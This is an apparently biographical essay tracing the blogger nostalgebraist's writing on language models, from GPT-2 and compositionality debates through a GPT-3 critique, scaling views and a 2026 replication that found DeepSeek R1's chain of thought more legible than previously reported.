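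By then GPT-2 could do dozens of things that had looked like deep problems in 2001. In nostalgebraist's words, it could "fucking write". They insisted on the swear word to distinguish really writing from just putting grammatical words on a page. But Marcus complained that this kind of AI had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence out of the meanings of its parts, which linguists call compositionality. Pinker called GPT-2's output "superficially plausible gobbledygook".

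nostalgebraist replied that GPT-2 was important evidence whether or not Marcus was right. If writing well requires compositionality, GPT-2 must have it somewhere, however well hidden. If GPT-2 doesn't have it, then writing well doesn't require it, which would be a surprising discovery. They made a similar point about the wug test, in which a child sees a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and has to come up with "wugs". nostalgebraist tried this kind of test on GPT-2 and got "kind of equivocal" results. So perhaps a machine can run without being able to walk, and anyone whose theory of language rules that out needs a new theory.

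This is a good argument about what a machine can do, but a weaker one about people. GPT-2 learned from far more text than any child hears, so people may still rely on compositionality even if GPT-2 managed without it. A skeptic in 2019 could also have said that GPT-2 didn't write very well, since its text soon became incoherent, though later models have weakened that objection.

nostalgebraist remarked in the essay that they were "supposed to be something like an 'AI researcher'" by this time. But it was language that excited them, and they were annoyed that the people who had got them interested in it now seemed to talk only about whether GPT-2 was the right path to AI.

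### The first experiments

Their enthusiasm came largely from playing with the model. Most people encountered GPT-2 on websites where they typed an opening and the model continued it. nostalgebraist thought this made the model seem less capable than it was, because there is no correct way to finish somebody else's paragraph. They preferred to fine-tune it on one kind of writing and then let it write without a prompt.

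One day, on a whim, they gave it 12 ebooks by Vladimir Nabokov. Six hours later, when they came back from work, it was writing things they thought would have been good even from Nabokov. Another project imitated "a certain notorious blogger", and the results were spookily good and often hilarious. Their most ambitious project used fine-tuning and some tricks for encoding text to make an interactive imitation of themselves, the approach behind Frank. As "a sort of expert on what I sound like", they found the results "trippy as hell".

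These are one reader's reactions, partly to samples they had picked themselves. A model trained for six hours on a dozen books may also memorize some sentences, so some of the good Nabokov imitations may have been copied from his books. Nostalgebraist is probably the best judge of the imitation of their own writing, but by 2025 even they were less impressed with the early versions.

### Second thoughts a year later

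About a year after writing the essay, nostalgebraist reviewed it and sorted its claims into three groups.

They said they still believed their main point. Scholars had written a lot about what a computer would need to do certain things with language, and now that a computer was doing some of them, they thought scholars should check which theories had survived. In their view, some leading scholars weren't doing this.

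The second group had been plausible in 2019 but no longer was. It included the idea that the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, was specially suited to language and might therefore reveal something about the brain. nostalgebraist's mind was changed by two OpenAI papers from 2020 on scaling, or how models improve as they get bigger and train on more data. The first made it seem more likely that an older type of network, the LSTM, would behave like GPT-2 if it had much more data and computing power. The second showed that what researchers knew about transformers and text also held for images, video and mathematics. If the same design works for all of those, its success with text reveals little about language in particular. nostalgebraist came to see transformers as just a "good default architecture" for the computers of the time.

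The third group was misleading. The essay presents modern networks as more or less what Marcus had asked for in 2001, which makes his later hostility look absurd. But Marcus had wanted researchers to deliberately build a good deal of human knowledge into the network, and nobody had designed the transformer that way. nostalgebraist had known about this difference when they wrote the essay. They thought they might have blurred it because they liked the irony, or because it was comforting to believe the disagreement wasn't real.

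nostalgebraist admits, as few writers do, to having made claims "for their aesthetic/emotional appeal". That is a reason to be a bit careful with the early posts, especially where an irony seems very neat. nostalgebraist still liked the essay's writing and humor, and it appeared in the LessWrong collection *The Engines of Cognition*.

### From Tumblr to LessWrong

Most of nostalgebraist's early LessWrong posts were crossposts from their blog, but at least one, *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, began as a comment on "Embedded World-Models", a LessWrong post about how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. "Embedded World-Models" came out in November 2018, a few months before GPT-2, so nostalgebraist's reply may be one of their first posts on the site.

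In it they mention that they had already explained elsewhere why they weren't enthusiastic about idealizations such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes and that no real computer could run. They now went further, arguing that anyone who properly accounts for agents being part of the world will find theories of this type irrelevant or useless. Many LessWrong members took such theories seriously, so nostalgebraist was disagreeing with them from early on.

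*GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020) is a more typical early post. In late May, another Tumblr user, argumate, asked nostalgebraist for "the goss" on how GPT-3 compared with GPT-2. nostalgebraist answered before reading OpenAI's paper very carefully, wrote a second post after another look, and combined the two for LessWrong. They added a note describing themselves as "an enthusiastic user of GPT-2", presumably so that readers wouldn't think they disliked language models.

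GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but much the same design. GPT-2 had surprised people by showing what size alone could do, and nostalgebraist thought everyone now knew this. They were more annoyed that OpenAI had filled the GPT-3 paper with scores on standard tests. Nostalgebraist compared this to boasting that a ten-year-old math prodigy, who hasn't proved any new theorems, can get a perfect score on the math SAT in under ten minutes.

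nostalgebraist thought OpenAI had neglected the most interesting result. The researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 succeeded six times out of six on this task, which is close to the wug test, but OpenAI tested around 40 other tasks much more thoroughly. nostalgebraist was also puzzled that the arithmetic tests gave GPT-3 50 solved problems before a new one, since a model that can already add shouldn't need that many examples to identify the task as addition.

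nostalgebraist later reviewed this post too. They thought it held up well, but they took several things back. Arguing about whether the model deserved the name GPT-3 had been "inane". Calling the paper about the least interesting one imaginable on transformers was "just wrong, even as hyperbole". They still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but they had treated this as settled when it wasn't.

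nostalgebraist's most serious mistake was about what OpenAI intended. They had thought it obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompting for practical work, and assumed that OpenAI was only using it to show what the model could do. They were "blindsided" when OpenAI started offering GPT-3 as a model that customers would control through prompts.

Some of the comments on LessWrong were so critical that nostalgebraist seriously wondered whether to keep posting this kind of writing there. They did, and readers responded well to the later posts, even those that repeated the same arguments. Nostalgebraist said they had "no good hypotheses" about why. Tone may have been a factor, since one section of the GPT-3 post is titled "On annoyance".

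Crossposts became less common. Of the 20 newest posts on nostalgebraist's profile in June 2026, only four link to Tumblr: two from fall 2020, one from April 2022, and *the void*.

### Between the enthusiasts and the skeptics

In the long 2021 essay on larger language models, nostalgebraist placed themselves between two groups. They saw many people on LessWrong who seriously worried that the first superhuman AI would be something like GPT, and others who weren't worried but often didn't seem to be paying attention. nostalgebraist had been following language models since the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, "blew my mind", and no bigger model had given them the same feeling.

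nostalgebraist agreed with most of the enthusiasts' argument. Models would keep getting better at predicting text as they got more data and computing power, and this might continue until the only errors left came from real randomness. A model that good would need a large share of human abilities, because people write about nearly everything they can do. But nostalgebraist wasn't convinced that models would improve fast enough to matter. Making a model ten times bigger might make it noticeably smarter, or it might take a hundred such increases.

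They also thought prompting was a bad way to find out what a language model can do. A mouse in a maze shows what it can do because there is food at the end. But if a language model's prompt seems to come from someone who is bad at math, the best continuation contains mistakes. nostalgebraist thought fine-tuning served the same purpose as the food. On most of the tests in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a prompt had done only about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, so either GPT-3 was much smarter than these results showed, or its enormous size had added very little.

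They wrote most of this in July 2021 and published it unfinished in November, with notes where they had changed their mind. For instance, they had written that new abilities nearly always appear gradually, but then learned of early results from BIG-Bench, a testing project, in which some abilities improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

The essay predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". Their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would produce little. The models have been impactful, but the prediction about reasoning was wrong. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

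nostalgebraist has conceded some ground on scaling. After ChatGPT came out, a reader of "chinchilla's wild implications" asked why anyone should expect more data to keep making models more useful. nostalgebraist answered that they would be wary of betting against it, provided the new data was interesting and had something to do with what people care about. They linked to an exchange they had had with Gwern a few years earlier, and said that Gwern's perspective "more than mine has been borne out over time".

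### Recent posts

They were still skeptical in March 2025. Anthropic was predicting that by late 2026 or 2027 there could be AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners and able to write "extremely good novels". nostalgebraist said they had written both novels and blog posts, and considered novels much harder. So they asked when a model would blog at a human level and write a post worth reading.

LessWrong's moderators typically removed posts by language models as not good enough. nostalgebraist found this "really, really weird". Blogging should have been easy for the models, since posts are short, readers forgive a lot of mistakes if the ideas are interesting, and the models had trained on more posts than anyone could read. nostalgebraist took it for granted that the models were impressive at math and coding, and wanted to know why that didn't carry over to blogging. One commenter suggested that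 a blogger first has to find something out, and that the models had nothing to write about. Another expected human-level blogging within a year or two, but added that human blogging is terrible on average.

nostalgebraist often puts disagreement in the form of a question. In June 2022 they asked "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", AGI being AI that can do most of what people can. They may already have had an answer in mind, because a week later they posted "wrapper-minds are the enemy", using their own name for an AI built around one fixed goal.

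They are also sometimes frank about why they argue. In a September 2024 post, they defended the usefulness of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They wrote it partly because OpenAI had decided to hide this reasoning from users of its model o1, which they saw as "a step down a very bad road". A commenter pointed out a flaw in how the post described one study. nostalgebraist replied with a long and rather strained defense, then used it later in the same comment as an example of how people leave out their real motives when they argue. They said they would probably never have written the defense if they hadn't wanted the post to look less confused.

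In April 2026 they returned to the subject with an experiment. A researcher who posts as Jozdien had reported that DeepSeek's R1 model often wrote gibberish in its chain of thought. This didn't match nostalgebraist's experience with R1, and they suspected that the company hosting the model for the study had set it up badly. They decided to check because people kept citing the result.

nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jozdien's code on the same 100 difficult science questions, three times each, but with a different host. Another language model scored how hard the reasoning was to read. The average fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no example scored above 5, whereas in the original paper 29.4 percent had scored above 7. R1 also got more of the answers right, 40.5 percent compared with 36.6 percent. This makes it unlikely that the new host was running a worse copy of the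 model, though nostalgebraist couldn't compare either one with DeepSeek's own version, which was no longer available.

Jozdien found this "pretty convincing", agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and apologized. But Jozdien said that unreadable reasoning might still help a model, even if readable reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed that they hadn't tested this, and said they had only meant that the unreadable reasoning was worse than readable reasoning.

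Ten days later they posted "llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)". It was still the newest post on their profile in June.
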